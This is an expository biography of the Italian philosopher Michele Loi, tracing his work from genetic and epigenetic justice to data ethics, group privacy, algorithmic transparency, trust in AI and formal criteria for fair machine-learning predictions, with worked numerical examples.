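# Michele Loi: from political philosophy to the ethics of algorithms

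## Training in political theory and early work on genetics and justice (to 2016)

Michele Loi is an Italian political philosopher who works on the ethics of data, the fairness of algorithms and the oversight of automated systems. In his early publications, he asked who should get genetic advantages once parents can choose them. He later applied the theories of justice from that debate to the question of when a statistical prediction treats people unfairly. Questions that philosophers had asked about genes and social class recurred there, in nearly the same form, as questions about software. At Zurich he was principal investigator for philosophy on a project about fairness in predictive analytics, according to the University of Zurich's *Michele Loi* page. By August 2026, according to Lawve AI's *Michele Loi* profile, he was an independent consultant in Milan, an adjunct professor of AI, ethics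 and law at the city's state university, and an adviser to AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog for automated decisions.

Loi took his doctorate in political theory at LUISS, a university in Rome. He then did ten years of postdoctoral research at San Raffaele University in Milan, in Braga in Portugal, at ETH Zurich and at the University of Zurich, in the order given by the biography on European Forum Alpbach's *Michele Loi* page. The Milan and Braga posts overlapped, since *Social Epigenetics and Equality of Opportunity* (Loi, Del Savio and Stupka, July 2013) lists both San Raffaele and the University of Minho, in Braga, as his affiliations. He was still at Minho's research centre for the humanities in March 2015, when he signed an essay from there. ETH Zurich comes next in the biography, so that post probably fell around 2015 or 2016.

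### Two theories of equal opportunity

In a Zotero profile from his San Raffaele years, Loi described his research on enhancement, the use of biomedical technology to augment the capacities of healthy people. He asked how society ought to distribute the potential benefits and burdens of genetic enhancement, and whether the possibility of altering human genetic potential means that philosophers should rethink the fundamental principles of social justice.

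The question about principles is harder, because the most influential modern theory of justice takes genes as given. John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice*, defined fair equality of opportunity as the principle that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social origin. If a cleaner's daughter and a banker's daughter are equally talented and driven, they should have equal chances of becoming surgeons. If the banker's daughter is more talented, the principle does not require equal chances. Rawls left the gap between the more and the less talented to a separate rule, the difference principle, which permits inequalities of income, wealth and power only where they do most for the worst-off group. Fair equality of opportunity has "lexical" priority over the difference principle, which means society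 may not trade away any of it for higher incomes.

Luck egalitarians instead consider inequalities unjust when they come from luck and acceptable when they come from choices people are responsible for. Being born with disadvantageous genes and being born into a poor family are both bad luck, so they count alike. Some luck egalitarians want to equalise the results of luck. Others, the prioritarians, think helping people is more urgent the worse off they are and the less responsible they are for it. Loi and colleagues point out that wanting society to remove inequalities for which nobody is responsible does not commit luck egalitarians to making the reckless sicker than the prudent. Luck egalitarians can be indifferent to other inequalities or even favour reducing them.

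### *Giustizia e genetica*

Loi's book on the subject, *Giustizia e genetica* ("Justice and genetics"), came out in Italian in 2011. It is about access to techniques that change or select a child's inherited traits before birth, by editing the germ line (the cells that pass genes to descendants) or selecting embryos before implantation. In a review of the book, *Enhancement umano e giustizia*, Zullo called it innovative, especially in Italy, where scholars had mostly treated enhancement as a problem for personal ethics rather than political philosophy.

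Rawls's theory needs a boundary between natural goods, such as talent, and social goods, such as schooling and money. A genome that parents have bought poses a problem for this distinction, because it could count as either a social good that consists of DNA or a natural good that society has increased. Until this is settled, it is unclear what fair equality of opportunity requires of a clinic that sells embryo selection.

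Loi found each of the available repairs inadequate. The philosopher Norman Daniels had extended Rawls to health care, aiming to keep people at the normal functioning of the species. This approach covers disease but not the enhancement of traits that are already normal. Luck egalitarianism covers enhancement too, but in Loi's view it covers too much, because taken strictly it leads to a genetic egalitarianism in which the state intrudes on private reproductive choices and levels them down. Ronald Dworkin's version, which compensates people for brute bad luck, would be expensive. Children do not choose the genes their parents chose for them, so the state would owe compensation for parental decisions as well as for accidents of nature.

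Loi's own proposal extends Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. It is modelled on what Rawls called the fair value of political liberties, which requires that every citizen have a fair and effective chance to use political rights as well as formally hold them. Loi argued that markets and democratic politics can distribute the benefits of cooperation fairly only if people start from roughly equal positions, and that the gaps between these positions should be no larger than the natural variation in human talent and motivation. Under his "extended" version of the principle, starting positions must not depend on the previous generation's wealth and power, whether these work through schools or through genes. Genetic differences therefore matter to justice only when the system of access to enhancement widens the gap in natural ability between classes over the long run.

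According to Zullo, Loi himself pointed out an awkward result of the extended principle. Grave genetic diseases tend to be rare, so they hardly shift the balance of power between classes, and the principle gives no reason to prevent them. Loi answered by treating their prevention as a matter of beneficence rather than justice. Where most citizens would accept a moral duty to help carriers avoid passing on a disease, the state may organise that help and tax people for it. This answer is consistent, but it makes help for a child with a devastating illness depend on what most citizens happen to regard as a duty, while justice gives firmer support to the ambitions of a gifted child from a poor family. A luck egalitarian would say that this gets the priorities wrong.

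*On the Very Idea of Genetic Justice* (2011) criticises a rival view, the political theorist Colin Farrelly's genetic difference principle. This prioritarian rule gives genetic benefits more weight when they go to people who are worse off. Loi argued, in the words of his subtitle, that Farrelly's approach "Cannot Tackle Genetic Complexity". Part of that complexity is the interaction between genes and environment. If a gene variant does harm in one kind of school or family but not in another, nobody can identify the genetically worst off without first settling what the schools and families will be like. Loi gave an example with two variants, P and R, and a society that could improve education for half its population. To the possible objection that a just society would improve those schools anyway, he replied that this holds for an ideal society but not for the real ones that Farrelly's principles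 address, where, for instance, international lenders may insist on a balanced budget. He also noted that Farrelly relied on a fair procedure of public deliberation to decide when other values justify restricting reproductive freedom, but had so far offered no comparable procedure for assessing how different goods interact. In Farrelly's book *Biologically Modified Justice*, the chapter *Genetic justice and the limitations of formulating distributive 'ideals'* (2016) is followed directly by another with the subtitle "a response to Loi".

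### Disadvantage that parents pass on

The puzzle had so far depended on technology that hardly anyone could buy. In their 2013 paper, Loi, Lorenzo Del Savio and Elia Stupka found the same puzzle in ordinary biology. Epigenetics is the study of heritable changes in how genes work that do not alter the DNA sequence. The standard example is methylation, the attachment of a small chemical group to the DNA, which helps regulate whether a gene is active. Such marks respond to the environment, many form early in life, and some seem to persist into later generations.

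The paper cites evidence that social position leaves marks of this kind. In Glasgow, people in the poorest neighbourhoods can expect to live 12 years less than people in the richest. One study there found lower methylation among severely deprived residents and manual workers, and lower methylation was associated with a higher risk of heart disease. Mothers' undernourishment during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 predicted a susceptibility to type II diabetes. When researchers fed rats a low-protein diet, the effects appeared in the next two generations and then vanished.

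On a luck egalitarian view, a person whose health suffered in the womb has a claim to help, because nobody is responsible for what happened to them there. An epigenetic test might one day show how large that claim is. In the paper's example, two children watch the same amount of television, but one has early epigenetic signs of asthma risk and should therefore come first for prevention. A negative test would not prove that somebody's later illness is their own fault, since bad luck can leave traces that no test detects.

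Rawls's theory is harder to apply, and the paper's best argument concerns it. Suppose a firm gives its managers more disciplinary power. Output rises, and subordinate workers earn €1,000 more a year. The difference principle supports this change. But the new regime also puts the workers under stress, and they smoke more and eat fattier food. This causes epigenetic changes that their children inherit, so at birth those children have a higher risk of metabolic disease than the managers' children. Does fair equality of opportunity, which has priority over the extra income, rule out the reform?

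On a strict reading, Rawls's principle of equality of opportunity does not cover these children, because it protects people with the same natural endowments and theirs differ from birth. On a broad reading it does, since their endowments differ only because of their parents' positions in the firm. Rawls wrote that social class should not affect the expectations of people with the same abilities and aspirations, and the broad reading includes cases where class affects those expectations through the body. Loi and colleagues hold that this reading is "at least equally plausible". The grandchild of a poor family inherits a risk that poverty produced, which looks much like inheriting a bad school. If the damage is irreversible, the only way to give the children equal opportunities is to make their parents' outcomes more equal, even though people usually defend equality of opportunity as the alternative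 to equality of outcome.

A Rawlsian could object to the argument on biological or philosophical grounds. The biology is the obvious weak point, since the paper acknowledges that evidence of direct epigenetic inheritance is sparse, and its strongest results come from rats. But the argument only needs children to be born with disadvantages caused by their parents' social position, and malnutrition during pregnancy would do that without any inheritance across several generations. The philosophical weak point is that the paper shows the broad reading of Rawls is available, but not that it is correct. Rawls's text assumes "a distribution of natural assets" and leaves open where the distribution came from. Still, defenders of the strict reading now have to explain why the moment of birth should matter so much if class causes the disadvantages that arise both before and after it.

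### Work, enhancement and the right to a test

In Braga, Loi turned to the labour market. Information technology had already made some skills far more valuable and others nearly worthless, and he thought that drugs or devices that sharpen the mind could do the same. In *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment*, Loi (2015) argued that even very cheap enhancers could widen the gap between a minority of experts, whose work benefits from extra brainpower, and a growing number of people in jobs where it adds little. He did not consider the usual worry, that only the rich will be able to afford enhancers, to be the only issue or the most important one.

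He made a companion argument about machines. If automation removes middle-class jobs, most workers may end up with worse abilities and prospects than before, even where the technology raises the demand for sophisticated skills in one place. Loi calls this "disenhancement". According to a commentary at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), most of the support for the argument comes from the economist David Autor's work on how technology polarises the workforce. The argument therefore depends on that work, and Loi put it conditionally. It was also his first step away from biology, since it concerned how computers affect people's life chances.

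In another paper from his years working on genetics, Loi defends people's right to buy a test of their own DNA without going through a doctor. Defenders of such tests usually appeal to autonomy or to the usefulness of the result. Loi appeals to self-ownership, an unexpected premise for a writer so close to Rawls. In *The Libertarian Right to Test Genetically*, a summary of that paper with a reply to critics, Loi (2017) argues that people own the DNA in their bodies as they own their kidneys, so they may have it analysed at their own expense, useful or not, provided they respect other people's rights. Wendy Bonython and Bruce Arnold objected that the right is incoherent, since relatives share genetic information and identical twins share the whole inherited sequence. Loi replied that owning a copy of a book, with the right to read it, differs from owning the copyright in the text. Each twin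 likewise owns one copy of the sequence, but neither may post all of it on Facebook without asking the other, who has a right to privacy.

He conceded that a coherent account of genetic privacy is a separate and unsolved task. His argument only shifts the burden of proof to those who want to restrict testing, who must show a conflict of rights. The argument relies on self-ownership, so readers who reject that principle will not accept the burden.

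In 2015 and 2016, Loi was a consultant on two World Health Organization documents. According to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Michele Loi* page, he coordinated the writing of the *Guidance for Managing Ethical Issues in Infectious Disease Outbreaks*. He also helped draft the *Guidelines on Ethical Issues in Public Health Surveillance*.

### The parallel problem in machine learning

The child with early signs of asthma got priority because of a prediction. Machine learning produces such predictions in large numbers, which raises the question of equal opportunity again. For example, a health service that cannot offer preventive care to everyone might use a program to predict who would fall ill without it, and offer the care to those people. The figures below are invented and cover two districts of 100 people each.

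| District | Predicted ill, would fall ill | Predicted ill, would stay well | Predicted well, would fall ill | Predicted well, would stay well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (a) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Rich (b) | 16 | 16 | 4 | 64 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, is 50% in the poor district and 20% in the rich one. *G* is a person's group, *Y* is 1 if the person would fall ill and 0 if not, and *Ŷ* is 1 if the program predicts illness and 0 if not. A group fairness criterion is a statistical condition for comparing how a predictor or decision rule treats different social groups. Three such criteria matter for Loi's later work.

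*Statistical parity* holds when each group receives the favourable decision, here the offer of care, at the same rate:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = b)

The program fails this test, since 50% of the poor district and 32% of the rich one get the offer.

*Separation* holds when, among people with the same true outcome, predictions are distributed alike in each group. For yes/no predictions this means equal error rates:

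P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = y, *G* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = y, *G* = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The program passes. In both districts, it picks out 80% of the people who would fall ill (40 of 50, and 16 of 20) and wrongly picks 20% of those who would stay well.

*Between-group calibration*, or sufficiency, turns the condition round. Among people with the same prediction, the true outcome should be equally frequent in each group:

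P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = ŷ, *G* = a) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = ŷ, *G* = b), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

The program fails here because a prediction of illness is right 80% of the time in the poor district and 50% of the time in the rich one. The criteria conflict because the base rates are unequal, not because of these particular numbers.

Rawls's principle similarly holds talent and willingness fixed and requires equal prospects across classes. Separation holds the true outcome fixed, calibration holds the prediction fixed, and statistical parity holds nothing fixed. Statistics cannot settle which of these a just institution should choose, just as biology could not settle whether an inherited risk counts as nature or as class. Loi addressed this choice in a 2018 paper on fair machine learning and economic models of equality of opportunity, for which Rankless' *Michele Loi* page lists Hoda Heidari, Krishna Gummadi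 and Andreas Krause as co-authors.

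## Zurich: data ethics, transparency and the first work on fair algorithms (2016–2021)

Loi began working on how to choose between fairness criteria at the University of Zurich. He was there by September 2018, the date of *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, by Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018). He belonged to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine and to the Digital Society Initiative, a university body that studies digital technology. In 2020 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the institute, according to the editors' biographies for *The Ethics of Cybersecurity*, by Christen, Gordijn and Loi (2020). AlgorithmWatch later listed him as a senior researcher at the institute and a research fellow at the initiative. According to European Forum Alpbach, he also worked as an expert for the European Medicines Agency and for Sienna, a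 project on AI and robotics.

In Zurich he wrote with a mathematician and computer scientists, so they had to state principles of justice in a form that someone could check against a program.

### Security, business data and group privacy, with Markus Christen

Loi worked with Markus Christen, the managing director of the Digital Society Initiative, on CANVAS, a European project on cybersecurity and values. *The Ethics of Cybersecurity*, which they edited with the Dublin ethicist Bert Gordijn, has 18 chapters on the conflicts between security and other goods. For instance, encrypting the signals of a medical implant protects the patient from hackers but drains the battery, so the patient needs surgery more often. In their own chapter, Loi and Christen argued that cybersecurity ethics needs an ethics of risk, because neither a list of ethical principles nor a list of rights is enough for such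 cases. Security measures only make harms more or less probable, and a right not to be harmed does not settle how large a risk a hospital may impose.

The two also helped write a code of ethics for companies. The Swiss Alliance for Data-Intensive Services, a network of companies and universities, presented a draft in Bern on 14 June 2019 and invited public comment, as the Digital Society Initiative reported in *Ethical code for data-based value creation presented* (2019). Loi was lead editor of the finished version, the Alliance's *Code of Ethics for Data-Based Value Creation* (2020). Under the code, companies should avoid harm, share benefits and burdens fairly, and let people decide for themselves. Three procedural values (control, transparency and accountability) concern how companies pursue these aims. The recommendations cover each stage of data use, from collection, storage and analysis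 to products that affect people. A model built from anonymous data can still discriminate, even though data protection law hardly applies to such data.

A checklist of seven questions helps companies find out whether they need the code. One yes is enough, for example to the question of whether the company uses forecasting systems supplied by others to make decisions about people. Under the code, companies should balance or rank values that conflict, but it gives no guidance on how to do so. It also recommends self-regulation as cheaper and more effective than legislation, which companies have an obvious interest in believing. The ethics charter of the Swiss industry association Swico (2021) builds on the code and contains 24 commitments.

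Loi and Christen also examined how data about one person can reveal something about another, a problem Loi had already met in the case of identical twins. According to the summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, their 2019 paper *Two concepts of group privacy* responds to the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument that groups may have privacy rights beyond those of their members. Loi and Christen agreed with him about one kind of privacy but not about the kind that big data threatens.

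They call the kind they accept "what happens in Vegas stays in Vegas" privacy. If four friends on a trip tell each other their secrets, none of the secrets is private to one person any longer, but the group still has privacy against everyone at home. The group's privacy is therefore more than the sum of its members'. A group with a shared history or shared goals can plausibly hold a right to such privacy. A football club, for example, has its own interest in hiding a player's personal troubles from opponents.

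*Inferential privacy* concerns what others can work out about people from a feature they share, such as smoking. An insurer can charge a smoker more based on data about other smokers, without learning any secret from that person. Loi and Christen argue that nobody can have an absolute right against such inferences. If smokers had one, they could have vetoed the research that linked smoking to cancer, which would have greatly harmed later generations. People also draw some inferences involuntarily, and they cannot have a duty to avoid what they cannot help doing.

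A limited right might survive these arguments, but Loi and Christen think it would belong to individuals. An algorithm may group people who drive red cars, eat rice and have long hair. These people do not know they form a group, so they have no common will and cannot exercise a right together. Loi and Christen also consider the harder case of a society that persecutes homosexuality so severely that gay people have no shared identity. Each of them has a strong interest in preventing an algorithm from identifying them, but Loi and Christen treat these as many similar individual interests. If gay people in such a society organise, they become the kind of group that can hold rights.

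The argument about who holds the right is persuasive, but an individual right to control one's own information gives little protection in practice, because a person who refuses to share any data cannot stop an inference that comes from other people's data. Loi and Christen accept this and assign much of the responsibility to the researchers and companies that produce the knowledge. Both also belonged to a Zurich team that advised insurers on these questions. *Big Data Ethics Recommendations for the Insurance Industry*, by Christen, George and colleagues (2019), presents results from this work.

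### Transparency and trust, with Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò

If companies are responsible for what their models do, outsiders need a way to judge those models. Loi worked on this with Eleonora Viganò, a colleague at his institute, and Andrea Ferrario, a mathematician who led a data analytics laboratory at ETH Zurich from 2018 to 2023 (Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, *Andrea Ferrario*). In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) begin by noting that many machine learning models are too complex even for their engineers to follow. A popular remedy is the counterfactual explanation. For example, a bank tells a rejected applicant which change, such as a higher income, would have led to a loan.

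This helps an applicant who wants to try again. But it assumes that the bank should judge people by these features, which a critic may dispute. It can also mislead, because a model that never uses race may still discriminate through postcodes, and no explanation of a single decision will reveal this. Conversely, an applicant may learn that the decision would have been different for someone of another race and conclude that the bank is racist, when it used race to equalise error rates between groups. The facts that matter most for justice, such as how errors are distributed across groups, can be seen only over many decisions.

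Loi and his co-authors therefore want the public to know what the algorithm is for and whether it works. Design publicity has four parts:

- *Value transparency*: the goals of the system, the moral limits on it, and the reasons for both.
- *Translation transparency*: how the designers turned these goals into something a computer can measure.
- *Performance transparency*: how far the system achieves the goals, and how and on what data somebody tested this.
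- *Consistency transparency*: proof that the operator applies the same rule to everyone.

Their main example is a stadium that considers using face recognition at its gates. The goal is to prevent a terrorist attack without treating visitors unfairly or disrupting the match. For translation, the vendor discloses that the system maximises the share of correct classifications, so admitting a terrorist and turning away a harmless fan count as equal errors. Fairness is translated into equal false-positive and false-negative rates across race and gender groups. For performance, the vendor publishes the accuracy, the error rates for each group, and the conditions in which the system works badly, such as poor light.

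Each disclosure gives people a claim to challenge. Security experts can reply that missing a terrorist is far worse than stopping a fan, and they would have a good case. If one visitor in a million is a terrorist, a system that admits everybody is correct 99.9999% of the time but stops no terrorists. The accuracy figure alone would look impressive, and people need the disclosure about translation to see why it is the wrong measure. Ethicists can dispute the definition of fairness, and campaigners can ask how the police compiled the database of terrorists' faces.

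Even a good system makes mistakes about some people. A borrower who would have repaid may be refused a loan, accept that the model is reasonable overall, and still ask why the bank cannot make an exception. Loi and colleagues answer by comparing the bank to a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving treatment by lottery. If the person in charge skips the lottery for the head physician's son, they fail to treat the other patients with equal respect. If everyone who asks gets an exception, the lottery can no longer allocate the treatment. Rawls held that people's shares are just when they result from just institutions, which he judged by their general tendencies. Loi and colleagues treat an algorithm as such an institution. In their view, its individual decisions, including the mistaken ones, are procedurally just when its goals and performance are justified and the operator applies it consistently.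 For the same reason, a company that retrains a model in a high-stakes setting should announce the change and show that it improves performance considerably.

This conclusion demands a lot of the borrower, and it holds only if the system is justified. Loi and colleagues accept that publishing a goal does not make it a good one, since they want disclosure to start a public argument without expecting it to settle the matter. But they do not explain how the public could make a bank change its model after winning that argument.

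The same three had already asked when people should rely on a system without checking it. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, define *simple trust* as willingness to rely on someone or something for a goal without gathering further information about them. A small child trusts a parent in this way. *Reflective trust* is the belief that the other party is trustworthy, meaning that there are objective reasons to rely on them unchecked. *Paradigmatic trust* combines the two. A person can have reflective trust without simple trust, as when a worker judges a colleague trustworthy but keeps checking the colleague's work because their countries were once at war. A data scientist may have paradigmatic trust in the predictions of a model she built and only simple trust in its value to the business, which she is in no position to judge.

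A family in debt may have good reason to hire an unknown babysitter because it can afford nobody else. Under this definition, the babysitter is then trustworthy relative to that family, and a cheap, inaccurate AI can be trustworthy relative to a poor company in the same way. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that making AI trustworthy in this relative sense is not a meaningful moral goal. It is often better to give people alternatives, even if they then have no reason to trust the AI they use now.

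Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, raise a difficulty for accounts that leave morality out. If trust is only a matter of evidence about performance, trustworthy AI is hard to tell apart from AI that is merely reliable. Ferrario and colleagues can best reply that their definition concerns reliance without checking, so it also depends on how much harm errors do and how much effort checking takes. A spam filter and a program that reads X-rays might make errors equally often, yet it would be sensible to leave only the filter unsupervised. This separates trustworthiness from reliability, but a program with a wicked purpose could still be trustworthy to its users. Ferrario and colleagues avoid moral definitions because current AI, unlike its developers, cannot have obligations. Something like design publicity is then needed to address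 whether the program's purpose is acceptable.

### Equality of opportunity, with Hoda Heidari, Krishna Gummadi and Andreas Krause

Design publicity requires a company to say which definition of fairness it has chosen and, if possible, why. Loi had already studied the reasons for such a choice with Heidari and Krause, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, and Gummadi, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Their paper appeared in 2019 in the proceedings of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) cites this version.

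They borrowed a model from economics. A person's *circumstances*, *c*, are everything for which nobody should hold that person accountable, such as the class they were born into. *Effort*, *e*, is everything that can justify inequality, so despite its name it can include talent. *Utility*, *u*, is the benefit the person ends up with under some policy. Let F(*u* | *c*, *e*) be the distribution of utility among people with circumstances *c* and effort *e*. Rawlsian equality of opportunity requires the same distribution for people with the same effort, whatever their circumstances:

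F(*u* | *c*, *e*) = F(*u* | *c*′, *e*), for all *c*, *c*′ and *e*

This assumes that circumstances do not affect effort. The assumption fails for the workers' children in Loi's 2013 paper, whose natural endowments differed because of their parents' jobs. The luck egalitarian condition, which comes from the economist John Roemer, allows for this by replacing effort with *π*, a person's rank in effort among people with the same circumstances:

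F(*u* | *c*, *π*) = F(*u* | *c*′, *π*), for all *c*, *c*′ and every *π* from 0 to 1

Suppose that years of education count as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Under the Rawlsian condition, Alice has the same job prospects as Bob. Under the luck egalitarian condition, she has the same prospects as Ben, since each is the best educated of their gender, and Bob may have worse prospects than she does.

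To apply this to algorithms, Heidari and colleagues treat the predictive model as the policy and group membership as a circumstance. They represent effort by *d*, the utility a person is due for what they are accountable for, such as the salary an employee's education and experience merit. The utility the person actually gets is *a*, and the difference, *u* = *a* − *d*, is what they gain or lose from the model's errors. Equal opportunity requires that people who are due the same utility have the same prospect of such gains and losses. Each fairness criterion then follows from an assumption about *d* and *a*.

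| Criterion | What people are due (*d*) | What people get (*a*) | Type of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | The prediction, *Ŷ* | Rawlsian |
| Separation | The true outcome, *Y* | The prediction, *Ŷ* | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The squared error, (*Ŷ* − *Y*)² | Rawlsian |
| Between-group calibration | The prediction, *Ŷ* | The true outcome, *Y* | Luck egalitarian |

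In the proof for separation, people who are due *Y* and get *Ŷ* have an advantage of *Ŷ* − *Y*. Among people with the same *Y*, this advantage can vary only because *Ŷ* varies. Giving each group the same distribution of advantage therefore means giving it the same distribution of predictions among people with the same true outcome, which is separation. The proof assumes that people with the same true outcome deserve the same, which is doubtful wherever past injustice shaped the outcomes, as when a borrower defaulted because employers discriminated against her.

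If everyone is due the same, the comparison ignores true outcomes and statistical parity follows. Equal accuracy also treats everyone as due the same, but it counts every error alike, whether it helps or harms the person. The invented health program, for example, satisfies equal accuracy because it makes 20 errors in each of the two districts. But in the poor district ten of those errors deny care to someone who will fall ill, compared with four in the rich district.

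Calibration requires the strangest assumption, that people deserve what the model predicts for them. Heidari and colleagues defend it with the example of drink-driving. The law punishes equally drunk drivers alike, whether or not they cause an accident, because only luck separates them. In another example, a model predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass an oral exam. Students are plausibly responsible for their chances of passing, and they benefit from passing rather than from the prediction. The model should therefore be right equally often about students of different races who get the same prediction.

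The proof for calibration is weak where it treats the two possible predictions as the only two ranks, because Roemer's ranks are positions within a group. If 50% of one group and 32% of another get the higher prediction, as in the two districts, a person at the 60th percentile gets it in the first group but not in the second. Roemer's condition would compare these two people, while calibration compares only people with the same prediction. Taken literally, the equivalence therefore holds only if both groups get each prediction at the same rate.

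The mapping helps explain the conflict between separation and calibration. Heidari and colleagues argue that there is often no moral reason to want both, because separation bases desert on the true outcome, calibration bases it on the prediction, and usually at most one of these is acceptable in a given setting.

They also proposed a measure that maximises the average utility of the worst-off group while limiting the model's total error. They tested it on data about crime in 1,994 American communities. A rival method quickly evened out errors between white-majority and other neighbourhoods, but left the disadvantaged group with much lower average utility. However, they made up the utility functions for the illustration, and a method that maximises utility has an obvious advantage when the results are compared by utility. The test shows that equalising errors can leave a disadvantaged group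 worse off than another method would, but not how often this happens.

The propositions lead from a moral assumption to a criterion, so they do not prove that everyone who uses separation holds the assumption about desert. A company might use it for a reason unconnected with equal opportunity. The framework also does not identify the right assumption for a particular bank or hospital. Somebody must first decide which features people are accountable for and how to estimate what they are due, which no dataset records. Heidari and colleagues leave these decisions to stakeholders and experts in the field, and mention Roemer's proposal that societies settle them democratically. Loi and his co-authors also assume that a society has already decided whether natural talent may justify inequality, although in *Giustizia e genetica* Loi had defended his own view of when differences in natural ability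 matter to justice.

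## Milan: when unequal predictions are unfair (2021–2024)

From September 2021 to August 2023, Loi held a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union research grant, in the mathematics department of the Politecnico di Milano. His project, "Fair predictions in health", started from the worry that medical software trained on past records may serve some groups of patients worse than others. According to *Ethical considerations of ML in healthcare*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Loi wanted to connect theories about allocating health care with research on fair machine learning, and to express ideas such as need, merit and responsibility in terms of probability. He also planned to check whether causal claims in fairness models still hold under different philosophical accounts of causation, and to apply this work to a few medical cases.

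He reported the results in CORDIS's *Fair predictions in health*. They include three articles on whether predictions can justify inequalities, another with Milan colleagues on the role of causality in discrimination, and a method for building values into software design. Despite the project's title, the main arguments use examples such as parole, film recommendations and school grants. Loi also wrote in the report that he had "faced resistance in traditional academic settings", without giving details, and that he now advised companies and NGOs, including AlgorithmWatch, on fairness and AI.

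Over the same years, the Swiss National Science Foundation funded a project on predictive analytics, and Loi led its philosophical side. His main partner was Christoph Heitz of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences. Joachim Baumann and Corinna Hertweck, who worked both there and at the University of Zurich, wrote several of the papers with them.

### Why the criteria conflict

The invented health program satisfied separation, but its predictions of illness were right less often in the rich district than in the poor one. Suppose engineers fix this. In each district, the new program still finds 80% of the people who would fall ill (its true positive rate), and 80% of its predictions of illness are now right (its precision).

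The program identifies 40 of the 50 people in the poor district who would fall ill, and 16 of the 20 in the rich district. If 80% of its predictions of illness are correct in both districts, it makes 50 such predictions in the poor district, and ten are wrong. Those ten are 20% of the 50 people there who would stay well. In the rich district it makes 20 predictions of illness, and the four wrong ones are 5% of the 80 people who would stay well. A healthy person in the poor district is therefore four times as likely to get a false prediction of illness as a healthy person in the rich district.

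For a base rate *b*, a true positive rate *t* and a precision *v*, the false positive rate is

*t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless every prediction of illness is right. Equal precision is only half of between-group calibration, which also covers the predictions that people will stay well.

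A dispute about COMPAS, a program that American authorities used in parole decisions, made the conflict famous. Critics called the program biased against minorities because its error rates differed between groups, but its scores were reasonably well calibrated between groups. Loi and Heitz (2022) point out in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the journalists who made the accusation gave no clear argument for why unequal error rates amount to discrimination.

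### When calibration is a requirement of fairness

To supply such an argument, Loi and Heitz adopt the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination. Someone discriminates against a person by treating them worse than another because they belong, or seem to belong, to a socially salient group. Such a group, for example a sex or a religion, shapes many kinds of social interaction. At least one of three things must also be true: acts of this type make the group worse off relative to others, they would do so if many people acted this way, or the discriminator acts from hostility or a belief that the group is inferior or should keep apart. Without this further requirement, a heterosexual man would discriminate against other men merely by not dating them.

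In the first of their two cases, miscalibration is unfair. Ann and Bob use a service that gives each film a score, which they take to be the probability that they will enjoy it. Watching a film they enjoy is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the true probability is *p*, watching is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever *p* is above 0.5. If all probabilities are equally common, Ann gets an average of 1/4 per film by following this rule, and no other rule does better.

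The scores are accurate for women, including Ann, but not for men, including Bob. Bob sometimes wastes an evening because his score is above 0.5 when the true probability is below it, and sometimes misses a film worth seeing because of the opposite error. He avoids harm only if every wrong score is on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability. Even that would not protect all men. A man with a good book to read, worth 0.5 to him, should watch only films with a probability above 0.75, so different errors would mislead him. The service therefore leaves men worse off than women, and Loi and Heitz conclude that it discriminates against men.

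Equal error rates would not solve the problem. Suppose the service wrongly recommends the same number of films to men and women, but the films it wrongly recommends to men have a true probability of about 0.1, and those it wrongly recommends to women about 0.4. Each such film leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. If every film Bob considers scores 0.5 and he enjoys exactly half of them, his scores are perfectly calibrated but useless. He averages zero while Ann still averages 1/4. Loi and Heitz have a good argument that miscalibrated scores are usually unfair in this setting, but calibrated scores can be unfair by the same definition.

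In their second case, a judge decides on parole using a label, "high risk" or "low risk". The labels have equal error rates for men and women, but the base rates of reoffending differ between the sexes, so the labels cannot be calibrated. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner who would not reoffend but stays in prison, and none for anyone else. Among prisoners who would not reoffend, men and women then suffer the same average harm. The judge is not hostile to either sex, so the further condition in the definition is not met and there is no discrimination.

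This result depends on whom we compare. Suppose that 50% of the men and 80% of the women would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly keeps 20% of each of these groups in prison. Then 10% of all the men and 16% of all the women suffer this harm. Loi and Heitz acknowledge the problem in a footnote. If the comparison should cover all prisoners, equal error rates are the wrong condition, but they prove that the right one would not require calibration either, so their main conclusion still holds. Their assumption that prison does no harm to those who would reoffend is harder to accept, and they concede that other ways of measuring harm might lead to other requirements.

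Others had taken firmer positions. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued that equal predictive accuracy mainly concerns what to believe, while error rates matter for how to act. Bob's case is a counterexample, because his bad scores lead him to act against his own interests. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel valued calibration because it makes a score mean the same thing for every group. Loi and Heitz reply that the judge can avoid discrimination without calibration.

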